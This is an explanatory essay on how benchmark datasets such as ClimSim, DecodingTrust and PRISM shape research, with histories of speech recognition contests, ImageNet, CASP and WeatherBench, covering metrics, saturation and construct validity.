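# ClimSim, DecodingTrust and PRISM: how benchmark datasets influence research

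## What benchmark datasets are and how they can influence research

A benchmark is a dataset with a defined task and a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare methods. The word comes from land surveying, where a bench mark was a groove in a surface that served as a fixed reference for measuring heights (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025, *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*). In machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs learn from examples, benchmarks became popular in the late 1980s and have been central ever since. Many researchers think benchmarks also influence the direction of research, and Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) write in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* that they "steer" progress. Three recent datasets, ClimSim, DecodingTrust and PRISM, are good cases for examining that claim.

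ClimSim contains 5.7 billion pairs of inputs and outputs from a detailed climate simulation. *ClimSim-Online* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) presents it as data for building parameterisations, the formulas or models that represent storms, clouds and other processes too small for a climate model's grid.

DecodingTrust is a set of tests for eight aspects of trustworthiness, including toxicity, privacy and fairness, in language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) applied it mainly to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found that misleading instructions easily led both to produce toxic and biased text.

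PRISM records what 1,500 people from 75 countries wanted from language models and how they rated the models' replies in 8,011 live conversations. Developers train or evaluate models using human feedback, which consists of ratings and comparisons. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected the data for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* to study this feedback, particularly whose feedback developers should use.

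ClimSim, DecodingTrust and PRISM come from different subjects and serve different purposes, but all won prizes in the same publication track of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. ClimSim and DecodingTrust won in 2023 (Globerson, Saenko and colleagues, *Announcing the NeurIPS 2023 Paper Awards*), and PRISM won in 2024 (Cuturi, Belgrave and colleagues, *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Best Paper Awards*). Each prize came within a year of the paper's first appearance, so it is evidence of the judges' opinion of the work, but hardly any evidence of what other people later did with it.

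### The parts of a benchmark

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) defines a benchmark as a combination of data and a metric that represents some task and that a community of researchers has adopted as a shared framework for comparing methods. By this definition, a dataset with a metric is not a benchmark until researchers adopt it.

The Iris dataset, popular for teaching and testing, shows how the parts of a benchmark fit together. It holds the lengths and widths of the sepals and petals of 150 iris flowers, 50 from each of three species. These measurements and the species names are the data, and the task is to name a flower's species from its four measurements. Suppose a researcher sets ten flowers aside as a held-out test set and releases the other 140 for training. Two teams each train a model on the 140 and run it on the ten. The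 researcher also publishes a baseline for them to beat, a crude rule that ignores the measurements and always answers "c". The results below are invented.

| Flower | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True species | a | c | b | b | a | c | c | b | a | c | |
| Model A | a | c | b | b | a | c | b | b | a | c | 90% |
| Model B | a | c | b | c | a | c | b | c | a | c | 70% |
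| Baseline | c | c | c | c | c | c | c | c | c | c | 40% |

The metric is accuracy, the share of correct answers. Sorting the last column from high to low gives the leaderboard. The ten flowers stay out of training because a model could memorise the other 140 and still fail on a flower it was not trained on.

Model A leads, but ten items are too few to show that it is better. The standard error of an accuracy *s* on *n* items is roughly √(*s*(1−*s*)/*n*). That gives 0.095 for Model A, 0.145 for Model B and 0.17 for the difference between them, so the gap would have to exceed about 0.34 to pass the usual 95% test, and it is 0.20. The models differ only on flowers 4 and 8, and A got both right. If the models were equally good, the same model would be right on both of these flowers half the time. If the accuracies stayed the same on 100 flowers, the threshold would fall to about 0.11 and A's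 lead would exceed it. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Real leaderboards work in much the same way. The computer scientist Yann LeCun kept an informal one on a personal website for MNIST, a set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. *Datasets* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2021) reproduces a snapshot from February 1999, in which error rates range from 12.0% for a simple linear classifier to 0.7% for the best neural network. Competitors who can submit repeatedly may end up tuning their models to the test set, so organisers sometimes split the held-out data a second time. In its contest for predicting film ratings, Netflix used half of about three million secret ratings for the running leaderboard and the other half to decide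 the winner.

According to an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems on why benchmarks have worked, rankings of image models replicate across datasets to a surprising degree, but the scores themselves do not. The same essay describes rankings of language models as less stable. Developers train these models on unknown amounts of material resembling the test, and on benchmarks that pool many tasks, adding some weak models to the comparison can change the order of the top ones.

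### Data for testing, data for training

The Iris example uses one dataset for both training and testing. Many benchmarks for language models, including DecodingTrust, are only for testing. They provide questions and a scoring rule, and developers choose their own training data. Training on DecodingTrust's prompts would defeat the purpose of the benchmark. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that developers could do this to get past the tests, so they kept newly generated prompts private.

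ClimSim provides data for both training and testing models. It covers ten simulated years. Yu and colleagues assign the first eight to training and validation and the last two to testing, and they include several baselines for comparison. The task is regression, which means that models predict quantities rather than categories, and scores reflect how close the predictions are to the simulated values.

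PRISM is the least like a benchmark of the three, although the NeurIPS announcement called it one. Developers can train models on its ratings and social scientists can analyse them, but Kirk and colleagues presented the data through three case studies rather than a single task with a single score. Models trained on the ratings and studies that reanalyse them are therefore better signs of its use than the number of entries on a leaderboard.

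All three datasets are arguably curated, meaning that someone chose what to include, documented the choices and maintains the result. The choices are clearest in PRISM, which recruited census-matched samples in the United Kingdom and the United States and ran 33 separate country studies so that the most active crowdworkers would not dominate the sample. Even so, the sample skews White, Western and educated, and everyone in it speaks English. ClimSim keeps every variable that passes between the host climate model and the small cloud simulations nested inside it. In its data sheet, DecodingTrust names two people responsible for maintenance, sets the licence and promises corrections and leaderboard updates, though only later records can show whether anyone kept those promises.

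### Construct validity and saturation

A benchmark can have all the necessary parts and still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. The idea comes from psychological testing, which deals with traits, such as personality, that nobody can observe directly. Bean and colleagues apply it to benchmarks by separating the phenomenon, the task and the metric. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. Problems can arise at each step. For instance, if a benchmark borrows questions from an exam that forbids calculators, the examiners will have picked easy numbers, and a high score will not predict how well a model handles larger ones. Of the 445 benchmarks in the review, 53.4% came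 with some evidence of construct validity.

DecodingTrust, for example, bases its fairness score on the gap between demographic groups in how often a model predicts a given outcome, and a smaller gap earns a higher score. A model that gives everybody the same answer has no gap and scores 100. Four small open models scored exactly 100, compared with 63.67 for GPT-4, and Wang and colleagues caution that a high fairness score also indicates weaker prediction. The concern with ClimSim is instead whether a learned component's accuracy on stored samples (offline skill) predicts the quality of a climate simulation with that component running inside it (online performance).

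Saturation is about how long a benchmark stays useful. A wide range of models now get below 0.5% error on MNIST, and researchers generally consider it too easy. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the highest that seems attainable. If the top models merely tie, perhaps all at a low level, the authors speak of stagnation. Their index is

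S = exp(−R²),

where R is the gap between the best and the fifth-best model, divided by the standard error of that gap. S equals 1 when the first and fifth models tie and falls to about 0.02 when the gap is twice the standard error.

Of 60 language-model benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or higher for saturation, which the authors class as high or very high. I would not rely heavily on that count.

 

The study treats a test of *n* items as if it had only √*n*, so that very large benchmarks do not dominate. When *n* itself was used, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, but their order barely changed, so the ranking depends less on this choice than the categories do. Saturation is not always a failure, because if the test was valid, it means that models have mastered the task.

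### Five kinds of influence

People who call a dataset influential may mean any of five things, and they often offer evidence of one as proof of another.

Citation is the easiest form of influence to achieve and to count, but a citation may be no more than a courtesy. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026), a history of a workshop series on trustworthy language technology, lists DecodingTrust among earlier benchmarks and credits it with one of the first broad evaluation protocols for proprietary models. This recognition doesn't show whether anyone ran the benchmark's tests.

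A benchmark dataset is used when somebody trains a model on it or scores one with it. Published results, competition entries and released models are evidence of use. Downloads are weaker evidence, because many people who download a dataset never do either. Many benchmarks get little use. Among 3,765 benchmarks for language and vision, Ott and colleagues found that only 51% had results from three or more points in time. Use is also concentrated. Of the language datasets with first results in 2018, the top 22% appeared in as many papers as all the others combined.

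A dataset changes methods when researchers adopt a technique because it performed well on that dataset. Evidence of this would be a technique that spread to other problems after succeeding on the dataset, and the evidence is stronger if researchers had previously neglected the technique.

It is harder to show that a dataset has changed the research agenda, the set of questions that a field's researchers choose to work on. This would require evidence that a topic's share of papers rose more after the release than it did for comparable topics, or that newcomers named the dataset as their reason for entering the field. The second test suits ClimSim because Yu and colleagues wanted to lower the entry barrier for machine-learning experts with no training in climate science.

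Finally, a benchmark dataset can influence practice outside research, though heavy use does not guarantee this. Raji and colleagues recall the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff's complaint that legions of researchers had sought the best iris or mushroom classifier with no apparent effect on botany or mycology. Good evidence of influence would be a forecasting centre that runs a component trained on the data, or a company that changes a product because of a test result. A law can also be evidence, but one that relies on benchmarks in general does not show the influence of any particular benchmark. Eriksson and colleagues describe how the European Union's AI Act, for example, gives benchmarks a part in classifying general-purpose models that pose systemic risks.

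### The counterfactual problem

All of this evidence is limited because nobody can observe what a field would have done without the dataset. People tend to build datasets for topics that already attract interest. A dataset released while interest is rising will gain citations and users as the topic grows, and look influential even if it changed nothing.

The problem is acute for DecodingTrust, which appeared in June 2023. Eriksson and colleagues cite a survey in which roughly 46% of the relevant AI safety benchmarks dated from 2023, and another 15 datasets followed in the first two months of 2024. Work on testing language models would very probably have multiplied without DecodingTrust. ClimSim also joined an existing line of research, as scientists had been training models on this type of climate simulation since at least 2018.

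Akhtar and colleagues found that heavily cited benchmarks tend to be more saturated, but the association was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for age (a correlation of 0.22, with p = 0.12). Older benchmarks have had more time to gather both citations and high scores. The raw correlation therefore doesn't establish that popularity causes saturation, though a sample of 60 benchmarks could have been too small to detect a modest effect.

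The Netflix contest influenced research methods by publicly demonstrating that matrix factorisation, which explains ratings through a few hidden traits of viewers and films, beat rival methods for making recommendations. Many people credit the contest with discovering that the technique works well for this purpose, but Barocas and colleagues point out that researchers had proposed it for films by 1998 and for search by 1990.

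Researchers can occasionally test a benchmark's influence by building an alternative for comparison. To study the role of ImageNet, the image collection central to the deep-learning boom of the 2010s, a team built ImageNot, a noisy dataset of the same size but otherwise as different as possible. They trained the main models of the period on it from scratch, and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems reports that the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. ImageNet's particular images therefore probably did not determine which methods did best. The experiment does not show whether researchers would have developed those methods as soon without a shared contest.

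## How shared test data changed AI, protein science and weather forecasting, from the 1980s to 2025

Speech recognition changed quickly in the late 1980s, image recognition in 2012, protein structure prediction in 2020 and weather forecasting between about 2022 and 2025, after researchers in each field began testing methods on the same data. People often cite these cases to show that a good benchmark can change a field. They are a useful standard for judging ClimSim, DecodingTrust and PRISM because historians can date each turning point and we know a fair amount about what researchers needed besides the data.

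### Speech recognition and the common task method

Until the mid-1980s, the US military research agency DARPA gave a few leading universities large grants for artificial intelligence and asked for little evidence of progress. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), a history that draws on 45 interviews, describes programme managers who lacked the expertise to assess the work and judged it partly by how nervous the speakers looked at project meetings. Speech recognition had a particularly poor reputation. In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, said it attracted funders in the same way as schemes for turning water into gasoline. DARPA stopped funding it in the mid-1970s for about ten years.

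When the agency returned to the subject, it wanted results that it could measure. Koch and Peterson credit the solution to Allen Sears, a programme manager who proposed scored competitions in 1985, and describe Charles Wayne as the successor who organised them. Barocas and colleagues give the credit to Wayne. Either way, the result was the common task method, which organises research around one shared dataset, one metric and open competition. For speech recognition it works like this:

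1. The funder chooses a task narrow enough to score, such as transcribing sentences that people read aloud from a limited vocabulary.
2. A neutral organisation records the speech, writes out the correct transcripts and divides the recordings into a training set and a test set. Wayne gave this job to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.
3. The organiser fixes the metric before anyone competes.
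4. Each team trains a system on the training set, runs it on the test recordings without having the transcripts, and sends in its answers.
5. The organiser scores every entry in the same way. In DARPA's scheme the winner got the grant, but all the teams had to share their methods.
6. The teams copy whatever worked, and the organiser sets another test, often a harder one.

The usual metric for speech is the word error rate,

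WER = (S + D + I) / N,

where S is the number of words the system got wrong, D the number it left out, I the number it added and N the number of words in the correct transcript. Suppose the speaker reads "Bright sunshine shimmers on the ocean" and the system returns "Bright sun shine shimmers on ocean". It has replaced "sunshine" with "sun", added "shine" and dropped "the", so it has made three errors in six words and its error rate is 50%. Missing "the" costs as much as missing "ocean", although the second mistake does far more damage to the meaning. Researchers knew that the measure was crude, but they could all calculate it and agree on the answer.

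The example sentence comes from TIMIT, a dataset that Texas Instruments and MIT made for the DARPA programme and that first appeared on CD-ROM in December 1988. It contains about five hours of speech from 630 people, who each read ten sentences. Like modern benchmarks, it had a fixed division into training and test data. Most of the speakers worked for Texas Instruments, 70% were men and 92% were white. Given this mix, Barocas and colleagues are not surprised that early speech recognisers performed unequally across groups.

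Wayne's first competition, in 1987, had only two entrants. Carnegie Mellon University brought a system of hand-written rules, and the company BBN brought a hidden Markov model. A model of this kind treats speech as a chain of unobserved states, roughly corresponding to sounds, each of which produces certain acoustic signals with certain probabilities. Given a recording A, the system looks for the word sequence W with the highest value of

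P(A | W) × P(W),

that is, the probability of hearing those sounds if the speaker said W, multiplied by the probability that anyone would say W at all. It learns both from examples. To everyone's surprise, BBN's system won by a small margin. Five more teams joined the following year, and Koch and Peterson report that the statistical approach then won decisively.

A narrow win over a single rival is weak evidence, so the second contest matters much more than the first. Together, the two contests seem to have changed which methods researchers took seriously. Hidden Markov models dated from the 1960s, but linguists had dismissed them as "dumb engineering". The competition produced a result that people who disagreed about theory could not easily dispute. It could not have succeeded much earlier, because computers had been too slow and digital recordings too scarce to train a model with so many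 adjustable numbers. The competition also changed how researchers worked. The speech researcher Kenneth Church recalled that people who had objected to being tested twice a year were soon testing themselves every hour.

### ImageNet and the contest of 2012

The common task method spread from speech to text and images, and its most famous result came from ImageNet. Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) introduced this collection of photographs in *ImageNet* to illustrate most English nouns. They took their categories from WordNet, a database that groups words into about 80,000 noun concepts and arranges them in a tree. For example, a husky is a kind of working dog, which is a kind of dog, and so on up to mammal. They wanted 500 to 1,000 good photographs for each concept.

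The team searched for photographs by typing each concept's synonyms into several image search engines. They also added words from the parent concept ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian to get more results. Only about one search result in ten showed the intended concept, so people had to check more than 10,000 candidates per concept on average.

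The checking nearly defeated the project. In *Where have we been?*, a set of slides looking back on ImageNet, Fei-Fei and Deng (2017) describe three attempts. They first considered paying undergraduates. With 40,000 concepts, 10,000 candidates for each, three people checking every image and a speed of two images a second, the job would take

40,000 × 10,000 × 3 / 2 = 600 million seconds,

or about 19 years of work without a break, divided by however many students they could hire. They then considered having software do part of the labelling, but a dataset built by machines could be no better than the algorithms of the day. The third attempt used Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments. Between 2007 and 2010, some 49,000 workers in 167 countries labelled the images. Koch and Peterson note that the pay was below the minimum wage, which researchers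 have since said they regret, and that a university could not otherwise have afforded the work.

Workers made mistakes and disagreed, so several of them voted on each image. The number of votes needed depended on the category. A single "yes" made it 85% likely that a picture showed a cat, but only 69% likely that it showed a Burmese cat. Three "yes" votes out of three raised these figures to 99% and 90%. Deng and colleagues therefore collected at least ten votes on each of a sample of images from every category, used them to estimate how reliable the voters were for that category, and then gathered votes on the remaining images until they reached a set level of confidence. An independent check of 80 categories found that 99.7% of the labels were right. ImageNet's first release had 3.2 million images in 5,247 categories, and by 2014 the collection had grown to 14.2 million in 21,841.

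From 2010 the ImageNet team ran an annual benchmark contest on a subset of the collection, with 1,000 categories, about 1.2 million training images and at least 100,000 test images. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) give the rules in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. Entrants received the test images without labels and submitted up to five guesses for each. The top-5 error was the share of images for which none of the guesses matched the label. The organisers allowed five guesses because each image had only one label. If a photograph labelled "strawberry" also contained an apple, a model that answered "apple" would not really be wrong. The organisers also tried two other error measures, and all three ranked the entries in the same order.

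| Year | Winner | Main method | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | hand-designed image features | 28.2% |
| 2011 | XRCE | hand-designed image features | 25.8% |
| 2012 | SuperVision (AlexNet) | deep neural network | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | deep neural networks | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | deep neural network | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | deep neural network | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | deep neural network | 2.25% |

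The figures up to 2014 come from Russakovsky and colleagues and the last two from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). The error fell sharply in 2012, when a team from the University of Toronto entered the network now known as AlexNet. The runner-up's error was 26.2%, nearly ten percentage points higher than AlexNet's. It was also slightly higher than the 2011 winner's, so without AlexNet the contest would have shown no progress that year (although the organisers had replaced 90 categories with breeds of dog, which may have made the task harder). The 15.3% error that many accounts give for AlexNet is from a version that used additional training data. With around 100,000 test images, chance cannot explain the gap between AlexNet and the runner-up. The 99.9% confidence intervals were 16.0–16.8% for AlexNet and 25.7–26.7% for the runner-up.

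A neural network is a stack of layers of simple units, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections between them. AlexNet was a convolutional network, which detects the same small patterns in every part of an image. Koch and Peterson point out that its design was nearly identical to that of a network Yann LeCun built in 1989. AlexNet was just much larger, with 60 million adjustable numbers (parameters) compared with about 10,000.

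Graphics processors and a simpler type of unit made that size possible. Graphics processors are chips that manufacturers developed for video games, and they do many simple calculations at once. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton report that training took five to six days on two graphics cards that a keen gamer could afford. The network was too big for one card's memory, so they put half of it on each card and connected the halves only at certain layers. The simpler unit outputs zero for any negative input and otherwise passes the input on unchanged. In a test on a smaller dataset, a network of these units reached a given training error six times faster than one with traditional units.

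The other was the number of labelled images. A network with 60 million parameters can easily memorise a small training set. Choosing one label out of 1,000 supplies about ten bits of information, so 1.2 million images supply about 12 million bits, and by this reckoning even ImageNet was too small. Krizhevsky and colleagues compensated by cutting random patches from each image and mirroring them, which multiplied the training set by 2,048, and by switching off half of the units at random in some layers during training. A network of this size would have had little chance of learning to classify new images from the datasets of a few years earlier, which had tens of thousands of images.

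An older benchmark of handwritten digits may have delayed the development of neural networks. According to Barocas and colleagues, interest in networks faded in the 1990s partly because a rival technique, the support vector machine, did about as well on the digits. Networks showed a clear advantage only on larger and more varied data.

Participation figures suggest that the data alone did not draw people to the ImageNet contest. Russakovsky and colleagues list 11 teams in 2010, 4 in 2011 and 6 in 2012. In 2013, after AlexNet's win, there were 24, and most of them used convolutional networks. The number of entries rose from 35 in the first year to 123 in 2014 and 172 in 2016. At the end of 2011, ImageNet was a well-made dataset whose contest was losing entrants. Fei-Fei and Deng had expected it to become a benchmark and to bring breakthroughs in object recognition, but they list the return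 of neural networks among the unexpected outcomes. Most users had little interest in the tree of concepts, which was central to the original design.

Deep learning would probably have taken over without ImageNet, though perhaps some years later. Researchers at Stanford began speeding up neural networks with graphics processors in 2007, and Koch and Peterson mention similar trends on other image datasets and in language processing. ImageNet gave networks enough examples to learn from and a public contest where specialists in other methods could see them win. Koch and Peterson argue that this success later narrowed the field into a monoculture.

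The organisers ended the ImageNet classification contest in 2017. The best entries had error rates well below the roughly 5% of a trained person on the same task, though this comparison slightly overstates the models' advantage, since many of the human mistakes came from not knowing dog breeds or forgetting that a category existed. The models' rankings held up better on new images than their scores did. Barocas and colleagues report that every model lost the equivalent of about five years of progress on a new test set that a team built by closely following the original procedure. Moritz Hardt, one of Barocas's two co-authors, has used the stability of the rankings to defend benchmarks.

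### Protein structure prediction and the blind contest

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding the shape by experiment can take months or years, so since the 1970s biologists had hoped to predict it from the amino acid sequence, which is much easier to obtain.

The Protein Data Bank provided an exceptional stock of examples for machine learning. This public archive of experimentally determined protein structures opened in 1971 with seven entries and held about 170,000 by 2020. It grew partly because journals and funders came to require scientists to deposit their structures there. Its US managers have put the average cost of determining a structure at around $100,000, which would make the experiments behind the collection worth roughly $17 billion. No one planning a machine-learning benchmark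 could have raised that much, but governments and universities spent it over half a century, mostly for other reasons.

The archive did not provide a fair test, because anyone could look up the answers. John Moult and others solved this problem in 1994 by founding CASP, the Critical Assessment of Protein Structure Prediction, which *Recent Progress of Protein Tertiary Structure Prediction* calls the gold standard for judging prediction methods. Every two years, the organisers collect proteins whose structures experimenters have just solved, or are about to solve, but have not made public. As *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* explains, entrants get only the sequences and have three weeks to send back predicted shapes. Some targets resemble proteins already in the archive, so a team can adapt a known structure. Others, the "free modelling" targets, have no detectable relative there.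 The organisers deliberately choose difficult proteins, and a typical CASP target is harder to predict than a random new entry in the archive.

The main score is GDT_TS. An assessor lays the predicted structure over the real one and counts how many amino acids are in nearly the right place, using one central carbon atom to mark the position of each. The score is

GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4,

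where P₁ is the percentage of these atoms within 1 ångström of their true position (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, about the width of a small atom), P₂ the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. If a prediction places 60% of the atoms within 1 ångström, 80% within 2, 92% within 4 and all of them within 8, it scores 83. A score just under 60 typically means that the overall fold is right, and one above 80 that most details are too. Averaging over four distances means that one badly misplaced loop does not ruin an otherwise good prediction, as it could with an ordinary average of squared errors.

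DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google's parent, first entered in 2018 and won with a system called AlphaFold. Another measure of similarity, the TM-score, runs from 0 to 1, with values above 0.5 indicating the same general fold. AlphaFold scored at least 0.7 on 24 of the 43 free-modelling domains (a domain is a part of a protein that folds on its own), while the next best method did so on 14. AlphaFold's predictions were still too rough for many purposes.

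AlphaFold2, the rebuilt system that DeepMind entered in 2020, was far better. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* gives its median GDT_TS as 92.4, which is in the range of structures found by experiment. On the hardest targets it usually scored above 80, while the second-best predictions scored below 60. Its advantage was smaller on easy proteins. *Protein Structure Prediction* reports that AlphaFold2's average TM-score was 0.95 on the easiest group of targets, compared with 0.85 for the best of five other methods, and 0.84 on free-modelling targets, compared with 0.61. *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* notes that other groups also made major improvements in the same contest.

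The results were so good that they aroused suspicion. Entrants are identified only by number, and at a meeting in August 2020 the assessor Nick Grishin remarked that group 427 was either close to solving the problem or had "cheated somehow". A laboratory at the meeting then entered a membrane protein whose structure it had been unable to work out from its own data, so nobody could have leaked the answer. Group 427, which turned out to be AlphaFold2, scored about 80 on it, and the next best groups scored about 55.

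The 2020 CASP contest tested AlphaFold2 on fewer than a hundred targets, far too few for training, so the model learned from the Protein Data Bank. It also used huge public collections of protein sequences. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often accompanies a mutation in the other over the course of evolution, so comparing related sequences gives clues about which parts are close together. Other groups had used this idea for years, and several had shown at earlier contests that it worked. DeepMind added a new network design, a large team and specialised chips equivalent to perhaps 100 to 200 graphics processors, which it ran for a few weeks.

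The archive was open to everybody, so a company could have trained the same model if CASP had never existed, but it would have had much more trouble convincing biologists. DeepMind's researchers had learned from previous contests which techniques were promising and how much they still had to improve, and the blind test gave their result immediate credibility in a field where they were newcomers. CASP had by then run for 26 years, and progress on the hardest targets had been slow for much of that time. A well-run benchmark can therefore go a long time without a breakthrough.

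### Weather forecasting and the ERA5 archive

For an ordinary weather forecast, a computer starts with an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere and uses physics to calculate, step by step, how air, heat and moisture will move. A learned forecast replaces these calculations with a model trained on many past examples of how the atmosphere changed.

The examples come mainly from ERA5, a reanalysis produced by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which supplies forecasts to national weather services. Weather stations, balloons, ships, aircraft and satellites have left an enormous but patchy record, and the instruments have changed over the decades. ECMWF fed these old observations into one modern forecasting system, which combined them with its own short forecasts to fill the gaps. The result is an hourly description of the whole atmosphere, now going back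 to 1940, on a grid with points about 31 km apart. ECMWF started releasing the data only in 2017, but ERA5 was its fifth generation of reanalysis and relied on measurements that governments had been paying for since long before then.

A few researchers were already training weather models when Rasp, Dueben and colleagues (2020) released *WeatherBench*. Each group used its own data and its own measure of error, however, so nobody could tell whose model was best. WeatherBench offered a simplified copy of part of ERA5, covering 1979 to 2018, with a fixed task, code and baselines that ranged from linear regression to physical models. The task was to predict a few quantities three and five days ahead, such as the height of a pressure surface about 5.5 km up, which shows the large-scale pattern of highs and lows. The main metric was the root mean square error,

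RMSE = √( (1/N) Σ wᵢ (fᵢ − oᵢ)² ),

where fᵢ is the forecast at grid point i, oᵢ is the value in ERA5 and N is the number of points. The weight wᵢ is proportional to the cosine of the latitude. Lines of longitude converge towards the poles, so a grid cell at 60° north covers half the area of one at the equator, and without the weights the polar regions would count for too much.

The simplification made the data much easier to use. On WeatherBench's coarsest grid, one map has 32 × 64 = 2,048 points. The same map has about a million points at a quarter of a degree, the resolution at which people usually download ERA5. A student could train a model on the small version with a single graphics card, without knowing weather centres' file formats. ClimSim later tried to do something similar for climate modelling. WeatherBench's coarsest grid is still in use, and *Prequential posteriors* (2025) tests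 a statistical method on an 8 × 16 patch of it covering Europe.

At first, learned forecasts were poor. For the pressure pattern three days ahead, the neural network among the original baselines had roughly four times the error of ECMWF's operational model. By the end of 2022, Huawei's Pangu-Weather and Google DeepMind's GraphCast both outperformed that model on most measures. GraphCast was more accurate than ECMWF's model on 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time, and it produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one specialised chip. On 25 February 2025, ECMWF began running its own learned model, AIFS, operationally alongside its physical model, and in July it added a version that produces many alternative forecasts.

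Several papers mentioned in *WeatherBench Probability* (2022) used WeatherBench data, as did the later model ClimaX. But Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and the earlier FourCastNet, made largely by the chip company Nvidia, were all trained on ERA5 data at a resolution of a quarter of a degree. The finest grid in WeatherBench was about 1.4 degrees, so the data that produced the breakthrough were not in the benchmark. Its successor, *WeatherBench 2*, released by a team from Google and ECMWF in August 2023, offered fine-grained data, open scoring code and a regularly updated website that compares the leading models. It came out some months after the first reports on Pangu-Weather and GraphCast, so it cannot have inspired them.

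The ERA5 archive contributed more to machine-learning weather forecasting than WeatherBench did. Without WeatherBench, Huawei, Nvidia and Google could still have trained their models and compared them with ECMWF's forecasts, as weather centres had been comparing forecasts with one another for decades. Without ERA5, they would have had to use older or coarser reanalyses, and without any reanalysis they would have had almost no suitable training data. WeatherBench probably brought machine-learning researchers to the problem in 2020 and 2021, when the results were not yet good enough to attract them. That may have saved the field a year or two, but there is no good way to check. Large companies were also becoming interested in scientific applications at the time, and AlphaFold2's success in 2020 surely encouraged them.

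Besides data, ECMWF supplies the starting conditions that a learned model needs. AIFS gets them from the centre's conventional system, which still combines each day's observations with a physical forecast. So far, learned models have replaced the part of forecasting that steps the weather forward in time, and they depend on the other parts.

The benchmarks have also had to change to meet forecasters' needs. The original WeatherBench evaluated a single forecast, whereas weather centres run many at once to estimate how uncertain the outcome is. *WeatherBench Probability* was an attempt to add this. Squared error has a related drawback. If a model predicts a storm in slightly the wrong place, it is penalised twice, once for the storm that did not happen and once for the one it missed. A vague forecast with a weak storm spread over both places can score better, though it is less useful for warnings.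 The reference data, ERA5, is itself partly the output of a model, so *WeatherReal* (2024) proposes scoring forecasts against measurements at weather stations.

### What the cases share and where they differ

In each case somebody had written down the input, the output and the score, which turned a scientific problem into a task that outsiders could attempt. Engineers did not need a theory of language to transcribe recordings, and the Toronto team did not need the image features that specialists had spent years designing. The companies that transformed protein prediction and weather forecasting were new to those subjects, although they hired experts.

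People also trusted the scores, for reasons that varied by benchmark. CASP is the most secure because the answers are not public when teams submit their predictions. ImageNet's organisers kept the test labels private. WeatherBench could not hide its test data because past weather is in a public archive, so a careless team could tune its model to the test period. Forecasters can also run a model every day and compare its forecasts with the weather that follows. Machine-learned forecasts were tested this way before ECMWF adopted a learned model.

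The third common feature is reliance on earlier spending. ImageNet needed new labels, but the photographs, WordNet and cheap graphics processors already existed. CASP and WeatherBench depended on archives that had cost far more than the benchmarks did. It is therefore easy to give a benchmark too much credit, since it is the part with a name, a paper and a leaderboard. The speech programme is the closest to an exception, because DARPA paid for the data, the contests and much of the research. It is also probably the best evidence of the four that a shared test can itself change researchers' minds, because many experts had rejected the method that won.

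The speech contests produced a clear result in their second year and ImageNet in its third, but CASP took 26 years. The difficulty of the problem and the state of computing explain this difference more than the quality of the tests does. ClimSim, DecodingTrust and PRISM are only about two or three years old, so they may still become important even if they have had little influence so far.

The scores also differ in how directly they reflect something useful. A predicted protein structure that is accurate to an ångström or two can directly help a biologist. Hardly anyone needed a program that sorted photographs into 1,000 arbitrary categories, including over a hundred dog breeds. According to Barocas and colleagues, the practical use of the ImageNet contest data was often pre-training, in which developers train a network on these images and then train it further for another purpose, such as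 recognising different species. Weather scores fall in between, because a low average error is useful but a forecaster may care most about the few days a year when the weather is dangerous.

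## How publishing a dataset became recognised research, 2018 to 2026

Before 2021, NeurIPS rarely accepted papers whose main contribution was a dataset. In *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track*, Vanschoren and Yeung (2021) estimated that the conference accepted fewer than five papers a year that proposed new datasets, and about ten that systematically compared algorithms across many datasets. In 2025, the new track accepted 497 papers. ClimSim, DecodingTrust and PRISM all appeared in this track, so its rules affected how their authors documented and released them.

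### Why dataset work earned little credit

Vanschoren and Yeung, who founded the track, thought incentives were largely to blame. A record score on one of a few famous datasets helped a paper get accepted, while papers that tested methods on less familiar, real-world data were harder to publish. The conference's reviewing guidelines also suited algorithms better than data. NeurIPS normally used double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers do not know each other's names, but a dataset often sits on a website that identifies its makers. Reviewers of a dataset also need to check things that do not apply to an algorithm, such as how the authors collected the data and whether the data will still be available in five years.

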